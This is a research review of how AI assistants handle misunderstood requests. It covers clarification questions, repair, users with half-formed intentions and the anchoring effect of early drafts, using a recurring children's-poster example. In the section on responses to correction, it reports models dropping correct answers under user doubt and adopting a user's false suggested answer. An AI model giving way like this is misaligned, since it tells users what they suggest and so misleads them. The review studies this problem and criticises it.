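People can't start to repair a misunderstanding if they say nothing about it. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) compared how people worked with GPT-4 and a human assistant on the same task, such as choosing gifts. When they disliked a human assistant's suggestion, they said so, explained why and corrected misunderstandings. With GPT-4, they tended to skip what they disliked and continue with what they liked.

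This was a small study, with four users and four assistants, and the people could speak to each other but had to type to the model. GPT-4 also produced long lists of suggestions, which made it easy to skip some. Still, skipping makes sense when a list of ten gift ideas contains two good ones, because explaining what is wrong with the other eight wastes time. Without an explanation, though, the model may suggest similar things again. It is harder to take only the good parts of a poster, but a client who generates ten posters and keeps the least bad one is also choosing without explaining what is wrong with the rest.

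Children also made fewer repairs with an AI partner. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *I Said Knight, Not Night!*, had 71 children aged four to eight make up stories, either with a person or with GPT-4 speaking through a smart speaker. The children tried to repair 45 times across 105 breakdowns with the AI, and 58 times across 74 breakdowns with a person. In a fifth of their repairs with the AI, they went along with its error, which none of them did with a person. For example, when one child said "Perhaps", the AI heard "a hat" and asked what colour it was, and the child smiled awkwardly and answered "Yellow".

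Most of the AI's breakdowns involved mishearing, and a person sitting beside a child is easier to correct than a loudspeaker. Adults who type may behave differently. But the yellow hat example shows that an exchange can run smoothly after a misunderstanding nobody has fixed. A system that takes a lack of complaints as approval would count that exchange as a success.

Written exchanges may also make it easier to leave a repair unfinished. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users often start repairs but frequently don't complete them.

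### How models respond to correction

When the client says "no, that's not what I meant", the system should look for another reading of her original request. Deleting the cartoons from the poster doesn't resolve the misunderstanding. Early studies suggest that models were poor at this. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Balaraman and colleagues in which GPT models often failed to take users' corrections into account. It also cites Pütz and Esposito, who argued in 2024 that models, unlike people, don't return to an earlier remark and consider what else it could have meant.

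Their own study, from April 2026, measured how five models react when a user questions an answer. They used 2,511 math word problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't, often because a necessary fact is missing. After each reply, they tried three follow-ups in separate conversations. One was "Are you sure?", another asked whether the model's specific answer was correct, and the third asked, "Shouldn't it be 36?", though 36 was never the right answer.

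A reliable partner would keep its correct answers and reconsider its wrong ones. For an unsolvable problem, the researchers counted a reply as correct if it said there was no answer and wrong if it gave a number. The ranges in the table cover the different follow-ups.

| Model | Kept a correct answer to a solvable problem | Kept a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% to 99.5% | 73.1% to 76.7% |
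| Phi-4 | 97.0% to 99.7% | 76.7% to 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% to 98.3% | 43.0% to 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller 70B version) | 56.6% to 69.1% | 43.5% to 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% to 92.2% | about 40% without the false suggestion |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their original answers. They rarely abandoned a correct answer, but they corrected only about 5% to 10% of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but it also abandoned at least 30% of its correct ones.

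Claude resisted the user's suggested answer on solvable problems but often adopted it on unsolvable ones. When the follow-up suggested no answer, Claude corrected 34% to 46% of its wrong answers to unsolvable problems. When the user suggested 36, it corrected only 13% and switched to a new wrong answer in another 39% of cases. It answered 36 on 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems, while the suggestion hardly affected GPT-4o. So Claude was easiest to mislead when the question left out information, as the client's request does.

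Some of these percentages are based on few cases. Claude got only about 50 of the solvable problems wrong, so its correction rate of between 12% and 24% on those problems reflects roughly 6 to 12 answers. The five models are also well behind today's best.

More importantly, unlike the client's correction, none of the follow-ups contained new information about what the user meant. "Are you sure?" pressures the model to reconsider its answer, whereas "I wanted less text" explains the request. Whether a model stubbornly defends its arithmetic or abandons correct sums, it might still cut the text when asked. The study is therefore better evidence about how models respond to doubt than about how well they use a clear explanation.

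It applies most directly to vague complaints. Suppose the client looks at a good draft and asks, "Are you sure about the shapes?" She may only want to hear the reasoning, but a model that gives way easily could remove the bold shapes she wanted. If she asks the same question about a draft with cartoons she didn't want, a model that rarely changes its answers could defend them. In both cases the system would do better to ask what is bothering her before it changes anything.

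Whether a system should defer also depends on what the disagreement is about. The client is the authority on what she meant by "appealing", so if she says she never meant cartoons, the system has no grounds to argue. But her authority doesn't extend to whether pale yellow letters are legible on white, so if she suggests them, a helpful system would tell her that children won't be able to read the title from the hallway, and would say so again if she asked whether it was sure.

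## When the person does not yet know what they want

The client is the authority on what she meant by "appealing", but only if she meant something in particular. So far she has had a poster in mind from the start, with little text and a few bold shapes. Suppose instead that this is her first poster, and she asked for something more appealing because the old one looked dull. She hasn't pictured a replacement, so there is no intention for the system to recover, and she couldn't have specified how much text to include by rewording her request.

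### The Henderson account

Abbaschian illustrates this with an invented office exchange. A manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that they needed something else but can't say what. Over two more exchanges, the request changes to a call to the client and then to a short summary for a meeting. No wording would have worked at the start, because the manager didn't yet have a message to convey.

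Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, shows why a better listener wouldn't have helped. If *p*(*m*) is the probability that the manager will settle on meaning *m*, the uncertainty in the intention itself is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*m*) · log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*m*)

A manager torn equally between the analysis, the call and the summary has about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about which one they want. Even a colleague who could read the manager's mind would be just as uncertain.

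Abbaschian's test is whether the speaker had a formed intention. If they did, and the listener took the words in another valid way, the speaker expressed the intention badly. If the speaker had no formed intention, the problem began before they chose any words. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so the test relies on what the speaker does next. Heavy revision, contradictory explanations and being unable to answer a direct question all suggest an unformed intention. A client who answers "one line of text" when asked had a formed intention, while one who asks for less text, then more pictures, then a different style probably didn't.

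These signs can mislead, though. People often know what they want but can't express it, so a client with a firm preference may also fail to answer. Showing her the same drafts on two days, in a different order, could help distinguish her from a client who hasn't decided. If her preference is settled, she should pick the same draft both times. The manager's needs might also have changed between messages. Abbaschian offers the case as an illustration and acknowledges that validating the test would require independent coders to apply it and compare their results.

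The pace of conversation partly explains unformed intentions. Abbaschian cites research on ten languages in which the typical gap between speakers was at most 300 milliseconds, while people need at least 600 to produce one word. Speakers therefore often start before they have worked out the whole message. But someone typing to a chatbot can take as long as she likes, so half-formed requests to AI systems need another explanation.

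### The gulf of envisioning

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) examines what language models leave the user to do. With ordinary software, a person works out which buttons will get her what she wants, and designers could mostly assume she already knew what that was. With a language model, she can state what she wants directly, so deciding what she wants becomes a larger part of the work. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between her initial intentions and a prompt that would get a good result.

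They divide this gulf into three gaps, using the example of someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor". She may not know how to turn her goal into a task the model can carry out, which they call the capability gap. She may know what she wants but not how to word it, which is the instruction gap. Or she may have no clear idea of what the toast should be about, which is the intentionality gap. Only the intentionality gap involves an unformed intention in Abbaschian's sense.

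Someone who writes the toast herself has to make decisions, such as whether to joke about Taylor's golf, that later help her judge the draft. Someone who receives a finished toast hasn't made those decisions and may struggle to say whether the model could do better. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues therefore expect people with less developed intentions to become more attached to the first output they see.

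The paper didn't test this prediction. The closest evidence it cites is an early study of artists drawing still lifes. Those who handled and rearranged the objects before drawing produced more original work and had more professional success years later. That fits the theory, but artists who were already better may also have explored more.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends narrowing the gulf from both sides, with interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand users better. But when a user hasn't decided what she wants, even a system that recognizes this still has to help her decide.

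### The Fantasia argument

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people tend to move from abstract goals to concrete ones as they work. A model trained to follow instructions, however, treats an early, abstract request as a complete order and finishes the work before the person has decided what they want. The paper calls such exchanges "Fantasia interactions", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep and is left with a flood.

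They describe three ways in which this goes wrong and propose a measure for each.

| Failure | Example for the poster | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Premature execution | The system draws a finished poster before the client has decided what it should achieve | Σ *e*<sub>*t*</sub> · (1 − *c*<sub>*t*</sub>) · *B*<sub>*t*</sub> |
| False satisfaction | She is pleased on the day but regrets the poster once it is on the wall | max(*s*<sub>end</sub> − *s*<sub>later</sub>, 0) |
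| Anchoring | Her final version keeps the crowded layout she saw first, though another would have suited her better | Σ *w*<sub>*t*</sub> · sim(*z*, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>) |

For each turn *t*, *e* is how firmly the system commits to one version, *c* is how clear the user is about what she wants, *B* is the amount of revision that follows, *y* is the system's output, and *w* is the weight given to the turn. Satisfaction is *s*, and the final result is *z*. If the system commits fully to one version of a poster (*e* = 1) and five rounds of revision follow (*B* = 5), the score for premature execution is 4 when the user's clarity is low (*c* = 0.2) and 0.5 when it is high (*c* = 0.9).

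Nobody has tested these measures, and the one for anchoring has a weakness. It is high whenever the final poster resembles the system's early drafts, even when the first draft was just right. To distinguish anchoring from a good first draft, researchers could randomly assign different first drafts to similar people and see how closely their final choices resemble the drafts they were shown.

As evidence of how these exchanges begin, Jo and colleagues cite studies in which people send vague prompts and explore by trial and error, and others in which models agree too readily or give long, confident answers. The harm that follows is less well established. Measuring false satisfaction, for example, requires data collected from people after the conversation, which researchers rarely have.

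They also criticise STaR-GATE and CollabLLM, the second of which rewards a response for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Both assume that the user has a fixed goal and has left part of it out. A client who hasn't decided what she wants can't supply the missing part, so when asked, she may guess or say she isn't sure.

To illustrate the problem, Jo and colleagues wrote 11 requests about writing, personal advice, mathematics and coding, and gave them to models trained with each method. CollabLLM often finished too soon. For example, when a student didn't understand why one step in finding a matrix's eigenvalues was necessary, it worked through the whole calculation. STaR-GATE often asked questions that didn't help. When a beginner asked why a short program printed 9 instead of a sum, the model asked how the user usually approached troubleshooting.

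These cases are weak evidence of how often either model fails, because the researchers wrote the requests and judged the answers themselves. In one coding case, they fault CollabLLM for giving a full solution without asking anything, yet the reply they print ends with a question. Some cases also concern a different problem. For example, the beginner with the faulty program knew what it should do, and the worry was that a ready-made correction would teach too little.

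They propose that the system identify the kind of work and the person's stage in it before choosing a response. For the poster, it would recognise a design task and infer that the client is still looking for an idea. It would then offer a few directions to compare, and draw a finished poster only after she had chosen one. It would also show her the stage it had inferred and let her return to an earlier one.

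Inferring the stage is the hard part. A student who needs to learn a method and an engineer who just needs the answer may type the same mathematics problem. A client with a museum poster in mind and one with nothing in mind could both ask for something "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system can ask for more context, but Jo and colleagues recognise that asking tries people's patience and can become paternalistic.

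### Drafts that narrow a person's ideas

Designers call sticking to a limited set of ideas without noticing "fixation". *FocusGen* (2026) cites an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people using an AI image generator had fewer and less varied ideas than people using traditional sources of inspiration. *Inkspire* (2025) describes the experiments on generative AI and fixation as contradictory. It also cites older design research in which polished images caused more fixation than rough sketches, a reason to worry about systems that start with a finished picture.

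Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, asked 24 people to make posters promoting habits such as spending less time on phones, once with ChatGPT and once with a system called HAICo. HAICo first shows a set of ideas, many from distant subjects such as mythology, on cards with small pictures. It draws a poster only when the user picks an idea or adds one.

| Average | ChatGPT | HAICo |
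|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas each person turned into images | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Novelty of the final posters, out of 5 | 2.41 | 3.22 |
| Requests for changes per idea | 2.94 | 1.56 |

Thirteen people told the researchers that the cards helped them get started. One said that at first "you may not know what you really want". But raters found no significant difference in how well the posters promoted the habit, and nobody measured whether people ended up with the poster they would have liked best.

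The comparison also can't show that ChatGPT's first image kept anyone from exploring other ideas. HAICo supplied ideas without being asked, which would lead people to try more of them even if early images had no such effect. A version of HAICo that showed the same ideas after the first poster would be a better test.

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) ran a larger experiment that did compare ways of helping. They asked 486 people to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In one group, each person wrote an idea of up to ten words and GPT-4.1 rewrote it. In another group, the model offered background knowledge and an analogy, let the person come up with alternatives, and then asked questions about the one they chose. A control group worked without AI.

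Four raters from a carmaker's innovation department scored the ideas. Rewriting improved quality most, by 0.55 standard deviations over the control group, compared with 0.36 for questions. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random rewritten idea would beat a random control idea about 65% of the time, and an idea developed through questions would beat it about 60% of the time. Rewriting was also much less work for the person.

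However, the rewritten ideas were more alike, and people felt less that the ideas were their own. Compared with people's first ideas, rewriting reduced diversity and questioning increased it. In a close analysis of 20 conversations from each group, 90% of people whose idea the model had rewritten accepted the result without developing it further. In the question group, one person's idea of using car cameras for video calls became a personal security system after the model mentioned that such cameras can work in the dark. A second experiment with 640 people, on products for students, supported the main findings.

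People who started with different ideas ended up with similar ones, which suggests that the model determined some of their choices. This loss of diversity is better evidence of anchoring than people's acceptance of rewrites, since many may have accepted a rewrite because it was better. The model's influence matters if the client wants a poster that reflects her camp, but much less if she just wants a good one.

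### Drafts that help a person decide

A person can also discover a preference by seeing something she dislikes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the result bland. The model asks what tone would be better, but the user doesn't know. One new draft feels too emotional and the next too distant. Only after seeing both drafts does the user realise that the essay should reveal something personal but with restraint.

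Kim and colleagues built simulated users that work this way. Each has a tree of wishes running from general to specific, such as "appealing", then "easy to take in", then "one line of text". If *I*<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of wishes the user has discovered by turn *t*, and *R*(*I*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the set just below them on the tree, then

*I*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *I*<sub>*t*</sub> ∪ { *i* ∈ *R*(*I*<sub>*t*</sub>) : the response shows *i* or asks about it specifically }

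A simulated client who knows only that she wants something "appealing" can't answer "What style would you like?", but she can recognise "easy to take in" if a draft has that quality or the system names it. A draft or suggestion that comes close also counts towards her discovering what she wants.

The researchers rewarded models for each wish they helped uncover and penalized long replies. In creative writing, their best version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% for discovery, compared with 39.0% for the same model when it was only instructed to help users discover what they want. The gain was smaller for drawing, the task closest to the poster, where the score rose from 47.0% to 48.9%.

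CollabLLM did slightly worse than the model it was trained from on all three main tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CollabLLM asking questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, while Jo and colleagues mainly fault it for finishing too early. Both explanations may be right, since Jo and colleagues also saw CollabLLM ask more questions about writing, and two of the three tasks were writing tasks.

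The simulation can't settle whether drafts do more good than harm. The researchers derived every tree from an existing text or picture, so each simulated user started with a complete target without knowing it. A draft could reveal part of that target but never change it, so the design ruled out anchoring.

Kim and colleagues also tested their model with 75 people, split into three groups, who wrote a story, poem or essay. In the group that used the model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of one person. Some users felt that the model had anticipated what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming or too standardised.

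Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal of preference. This could mean that people's first direction usually suits them, which would support producing quick drafts. But it could also mean that people became fixed on the first draft.

### When to draft first

The case for drafting first is strongest when drafts are cheap and the person is willing to reject them. Suppose that, if the client saw every option, there is a 0.6 chance that she would choose cartoons, a 0.3 chance that she would choose bold shapes and a 0.1 chance that she would choose a photograph. The system draws cartoons first. If they aren't what she would have chosen, she settles for them anyway with probability *a*. Otherwise she objects, and the system draws bold shapes. The chance that she ends up with her favourite after two drafts is

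0.6 + (1 − *a*) × 0.3

This is 0.9 if she never settles and 0.75 if she settles half the time. Two rough sketches shown side by side would give her a 0.9 chance either way, if she judges them equally carefully. So a system can keep most of the benefit of a quick draft and reduce the risk by showing more than one rough version.

The calculation assumes that she already has a favourite. If the first draft forms her taste, she may have had no earlier preference for it to displace. It is then better to ask whether she is still happy with the poster after seeing some alternatives, or after it has hung in the hallway for a month.

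Many people would also rather have someone else decide. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues accept that it can be sensible to state only the goal when a satisfactory answer is enough, because developing an intention takes effort. A busy client who would be content with any cheerful, legible poster loses nothing if the system chooses the colours, and reviewing nine concepts would waste her afternoon. Five of the people who tried HAICo still saw a use for ChatGPT when they already had a clear picture in mind, so going straight to a finished draft can also suit people who know what they want.

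The argument for waiting is stronger when making the decisions is part of the purpose of the task. A student who receives a finished solution may miss what the exercise was meant to teach, and someone writing about a painful experience may adopt the model's account of it. Waiting also matters when an agent acts on a vague request, because a person who realizes what she wants only after reading an email can't change it once it has been sent. The agent can show her a draft without sending it.

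## How much clarification and repair improve the match with intent

Questions, lists and rough drafts take up the client's time, so it matters how much closer they bring the poster to the one she wanted. To measure this, researchers have to know what a person wanted. They can set a target in advance, for example by giving people a picture to reproduce, or ask people afterwards whether they got what they had in mind. A fixed target makes results easy to score, but it removes part of the client's problem, because participants don't have to work out what they want.

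The benefit also depends on what caused the mismatch. The system may lack a fact that the client knows, such as where the poster will hang. She may have changed her mind since she wrote the request. Or she and the system may mean different things by "appealing". Researchers have measured this benefit well for missing facts, mostly in simulations for changed goals, and very rarely for differing meanings.

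### What missing facts cost

The simplest way to measure the effect of an omission is to fill it in and ask again. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Users Leave Unsaid* with 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to state what the original left out, and three people checked the rewrites. For example, one person had taken down a hook and asked how to remove "this part" that remained. The rewritten question asked about the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook. Models then answered both versions, and another model graded the answers against a checklist.

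| Model | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

Across six models, the gains on Korean questions ranged from 7.8 to 21.7 percentage points. In a smaller test with 100 English questions, four models gained 3.2 to 6.6 points. Choi and colleagues think the gains were larger in Korean partly because those questions relied more on local knowledge.

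Web search didn't make up for the context missing from questions like "How do I do this?", which contain nothing to search for. GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions with web search and 57.6% on the rewritten ones without it.

These gains are a rough upper limit on what clarifying questions could add for these models. The rewrites supplied the context without any model having to notice a gap, word a question or interpret the reply. They also described what the pictures showed, which the models would otherwise have had to work out. For example, one person asked whether there were more than three baby dragons, and the rewrite named the game and the character who sets the task. The researchers had also dropped questions that older models answered well, so the gains on ordinary questions may be smaller.

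Even with the missing context filled in, GPT-5 missed more than 40% of the checklist points. Some of these failures came from a lack of local knowledge rather than from unclear wording. Shown orange bags beside a rural road, models took them for safety markers or wasp traps, while Korean drivers would recognise them as sandbags for winter. Asking the user for clarification wouldn't have helped, because she didn't know what the bags were either.

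The study covers only missing facts. Choi and colleagues filtered out questions that were too subjective to check, which would have excluded a request like the client's.

### Recovering hidden details by asking

An assistant that has to ask for missing facts will usually get only some of them. Pranav and colleagues measured how many by building requests with known omissions. They split long written descriptions of photographs into small details, such as the colour of a car, and hid between 1 and 15 details from each description, favouring the important ones. A language model turned the rest into a short request. A simulated user had the full description and answered the assistant's questions, but was told never to volunteer anything. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then wrote its own description of the picture, and another model checked it for each hidden detail.

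The score also served as the reward in training. If *k* is the number of hidden details, and *χ*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when the final description *y* contains detail *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

*r* = (1/*k*) · Σ *χ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*)

An assistant that recovered seven of ten hidden details received a reward of 0.7. For each request, the assistant held 32 conversations, and the training method compared each reward with the group's average. If the average was 0.5, a conversation that scored 0.7 counted as +0.2 and one that scored 0.4 counted as −0.1. Training then made the choices in above-average conversations more likely. A detail that the assistant could guess from the request would turn up in nearly all 32 conversations and raise the average, so guessing it gave a conversation almost no advantage over the others. The assistant thus learned which questions were valuable without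 calculating the value of information for each one.

The table shows how many hidden details the assistant recovered for 78 new pictures when the simulated user answered every question.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Asking clarifying questions raised the untrained assistant's score by about 13 points, and training it to ask better questions added about 50 more. Training made no significant difference when the assistant couldn't ask questions, so the improvement came from the conversation rather than from better guessing.

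The trained assistant's questions were also about 22 to 37 words longer and drew longer answers, so it may have learned to fit more into each question as well as to choose better ones. Pranav and colleagues checked this in tests where the assistants decided how much to ask. Training raised recovery by 45 to 58 points in these tests, but by only 6 to 17 points after they adjusted for the number of questions and the length of everything both sides wrote. Much of the difference arose because the untrained assistant rarely asked anything unless it had to.

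The trained assistant also stopped too soon when it could decide how many questions to ask. It recovered 7 to 13 points less on average than when it had to ask one question per hidden detail.

Some simulated users lost patience and stopped answering questions. If the assistant could ask up to *B* questions, the chance that a user would answer no more than *b* of them was (*b*/*B*)<sup>1.5</sup>. With a limit of ten questions, about 35% of users would answer five or fewer. The trained assistant still recovered 69.1% of the details from these impatient users. A version trained on impatient users did slightly worse, at 65.9%, even though that training might have taught it to ask its most important questions first.

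### The same assistant with 76 people

Pranav and colleagues then tested the trained and untrained assistants with people. The 76 participants each completed six rounds, three with each assistant, for a total of 456. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any time. The assistant then wrote a final description for an image generator.

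To measure progress, the researchers compared the images and texts with the photograph and its full description, using the same kind of similarity score that Jiang and colleagues used for models' responses, where a perfect match is 1. The gain is how much closer the final version came than the participant's first prompt:

gain = similarity(final version, target) − similarity(first version, target)

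| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the image towards the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain of the text towards the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the exchange | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |

With the trained assistant, both gains roughly doubled, and people answered about two fewer questions and finished a minute and a half sooner. They read and wrote more, however, because its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer. The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. When they answered one or none, the two assistants did not differ significantly.

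This is the best direct evidence that training an assistant to ask can bring results closer to what people intend. But the gains are small in absolute terms, and the study did not measure whether people could see the difference or preferred the result. It compared the trained assistant only with an untrained version of the same small model, so it doesn't show how the assistant compares with a leading model simply told to ask. No group spent the same time rewriting their own prompts, which the client would probably do if nobody asked her anything.

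The participants' task was also easier than the client's, because they could consult the photograph throughout if the assistant asked, for example, what colour the car was. The client has no photograph of the right poster to consult if the system asks how playful it should be. Even with the photograph, and although half of their first prompts contained 74 words or more, the participants had left out enough for the questions to help.

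### Agents whose users misspeak

In the photograph task, people have an incentive to describe the target accurately, and the target stays the same. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a test in which simulated users leave things out, get facts wrong, lose patience and change their minds. The tasks come from two existing tests for agents. In WebShop, an agent buys a product from an online shop, and in τ²-bench, it handles requests from customers of a retailer or an airline.

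In one task, the user wants black jeans of a certain cut in size 3X-Large for under $20. The request replaces the price with "options that fit my budget". Fourteen purchases satisfy the user's wishes, while 25 satisfy the request, so omitting the price changes which purchases qualify. The researchers checked every altered request this way.

Each user starts with about ten units of patience. A question uses two and a rejected proposal uses four, so ten units allow five questions, or one question and two rejected proposals. The next table shows the average scores.

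| Method | WebShop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Plain asking | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Belief graph | 45.6% | 62.3% | 51.1% |
| Best method on each | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |

In Zhang and colleagues' WebShop results, whether asking helped depended heavily on the questions. They write that asking "consistently improves performance", but a method that uses a belief graph to choose its questions scored about seven points below not asking. It recovered everything the user had left unsaid in only 14% of tasks, compared with 34% for plain asking, and it still used up the user's patience. Two other methods beat not asking by less than one point.

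Asking helped much more on the customer service tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the consequences of a mistake, since an agent that misunderstands a customer may change the wrong order. The scoring may also contribute, because WebShop gives partial credit for a near miss, while the customer service tasks are pass or fail.

Agents that couldn't ask clarifying questions could still propose answers, and users sometimes gave a hint when they rejected one. The comparison therefore measures what questions add to trial and error. An agent that had to be right on the first attempt would probably gain more from asking.

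Asking questions also helped more when a request contained several faults. With four faults, the agent succeeded on 6.8% of the airline tasks without questions and 46.5% with plain asking. On the retail tasks, the advantage of plain asking grew only slightly, from about 18 to 23 percentage points.

### Earned and inferred success

An agent can buy the right jeans without ever learning the user's budget, simply because the pair it picked happened to cost $18. Drift-Bench++ separates such cases from those in which the agent found out everything it needed. Let *S* be the score on a task, and let *R* be 1 if the agent recovered every hidden requirement before its final answer and 0 if it didn't. Then

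earned = average of *S* · *R*

inferred = average of *S* · (1 − *R*)

The earned and inferred parts add up to the average score on tasks with something hidden. With plain asking on WebShop, the earned part was 19.2 points and the inferred part 31.4, so about 62% of the score came from tasks on which the agent never learned everything. Some of this was luck, but some was probably sensible guessing, and Zhang and colleagues don't count it against the agent. If the client gets a poster she likes, she may not care how the system arrived at it unless she orders ten more, since a lucky guess may not work again.

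When the retail results are split this way, most of the improvement from plain asking came on tasks where the agent still hadn't recovered all the requirements. Asking raised the earned part only from 27.6 to 31.3 points, but doubled the inferred part from 16.0 to 32.2. The agent may have recovered enough of the requirements to guess the others. The strict definition of "earned" may also miss much of what questions contribute, since an agent that learns three of four requirements gets no earned credit.

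### When the goal changes without notice

The users in Drift-Bench++ can also change their minds without saying so. For example, a user who wanted black jeans may now want grey ones. Her later answers reflect the new preference, but the agent finds out only if it asks about colour again or proposes the wrong pair. Sometimes the agent's question prompts the change, just as a question about cartoons might make the client wonder whether she wants them.

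Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with these changes switched off.

| Tasks | Goal | No questions | Plain asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Fixed | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| WebShop | May change | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| Retail | Fixed | 73.4% | 86.9% |
| Retail | May change | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| Airline | Fixed | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| Airline | May change | 46.6% | 55.3% |

Silent changes to the goal lowered every score, by as much as 24 points for the retail agent that couldn't ask questions. They also made questions a little more useful. On the retail tasks, plain asking added about 13 points when the goal was fixed and about 18 when it could change. But it recovered everything hidden in only 42% of those tasks when the goal could change, compared with 82% when it was fixed.

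Many failures came from continuing to pursue the old goal. In 72% of plain asking's failures on retail tasks after a change that affected the answer, its final answer would have been right for the earlier goal. A poster system could fail in the same way if it correctly recorded the client's answer about text but kept using it after she saw a draft and changed her mind. Asking whether an earlier answer still holds takes little effort and might prevent some of these failures.

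A real client would often say that she had changed her mind, so the silent version is a hard case. The table also doesn't show how often people's goals change in practice.

### Misalignment in a deployed product

Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 real-user sessions from an agent product over ten weeks. Among the sessions on which two language models, acting as judges, agreed, they report that 23.7% showed some misalignment between the request and the user's intent. The percentage therefore does not apply to all 16,596 sessions.

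Suppose the judges agreed on 60% of the sessions. They would then have agreed that about 14% of all sessions were misaligned, and the true share could be as high as 54%, depending on the sessions they disagreed about. The 23.7% figure is probably too low if judges agree more easily on sessions in which nothing went wrong, but it may be too high if they agree more easily on obvious corrections.

The sample also includes only sessions in which the user wrote at least two messages, because a correction can only appear after the first. Some users who wrote one message will have got what they wanted, and others will have given up, so the figure is not an estimate of how often requests to AI systems go wrong in general.

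The misaligned sessions involved more tool use and received lower quality scores than matched sessions without misalignment. Misunderstandings may have caused this, but difficult tasks could also produce both more misunderstandings and worse results, and matching may not fully control for difficulty. The data suggest that the faults in the simulated tasks also occur in real use. They can't show how many of these faults a clarifying question would have prevented, because nobody compared different ways of responding.

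### Correcting a result over many rounds

The evidence so far is mostly about clarification. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied something close to repair in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI system in ordinary language what a program should do and leaving the code to it. In this study, people improved a drawing of an animal step by step to match a reference picture, while GPT-5 wrote the code that drew it.

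In each round, a person compared the latest drawing with the previous one, kept the better of the two and wrote an instruction for improving it. Forty-nine people took part in 30 series of 15 rounds each. In another 30 series, GPT-5 did the comparing and instructing as well. A separate group of people rated how similar the drawings were to the reference pictures.

The first drawings were about equally good. With people in charge, the drawings improved by 23.4% over the rounds, while with GPT-5 in charge they got worse. People and GPT-5 had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts alone can't explain the improvement. Hu and colleagues then split the two roles to see which mattered more. The table gives the average ratings for the last three rounds.

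| Who gave the instructions | Who chose which drawing to keep | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 2.7 |
| People | GPT-5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.7 |

The instructions made the larger difference. People wrote about 18 words on average, usually about what to change, while GPT-5 wrote about 755 words, mostly describing the target. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't stop the decline, so length wasn't the main problem. Hu and colleagues think people were better at spotting what was wrong with the current drawing. This suggests the client would do better to say what to fix than to attach a museum poster and tell the system to keep going until its design looks similar.

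When people gave instructions but couldn't go back to an earlier drawing because each new one replaced it, the final rating fell from 2.7 to 2.3. This supports keeping earlier versions of a poster.

People rated the drawings, which is better evidence of a match than a similarity score from a model. GPT-5's ratings were almost the same for the series led by people and the series led by GPT-5, so a researcher who had relied on them would have missed the main finding.

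The study provides less evidence about misunderstandings, because the instructor could see the target in every round and never had to explain what a word like "playful" meant. It also compared people with models as instructors, not different ways for a person to correct a result. Stronger models may do better. Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to the people's results than GPT-5 did, although its drawings didn't improve over the rounds either, and current models are much stronger than both.

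### How well simulated users stand in for people

Much of this evidence comes from simulated users, which are cheap and can hold thousands of conversations but behave differently from people. *AutoSim* (2026) compared simulated and real users of a conversational search system and found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. Even when the model simulating users was told to be brief or shown examples of real messages, its conversations were not hard to distinguish from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap, including some simulated behaviour that didn't occur among real users.

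A simulated user who writes long, complete messages leaves out less than a person does, which could make clarification look less necessary than it is. But if that user also answers every question fully and correctly, asking for clarification will look more effective than it is. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from a simulation alone which is larger.

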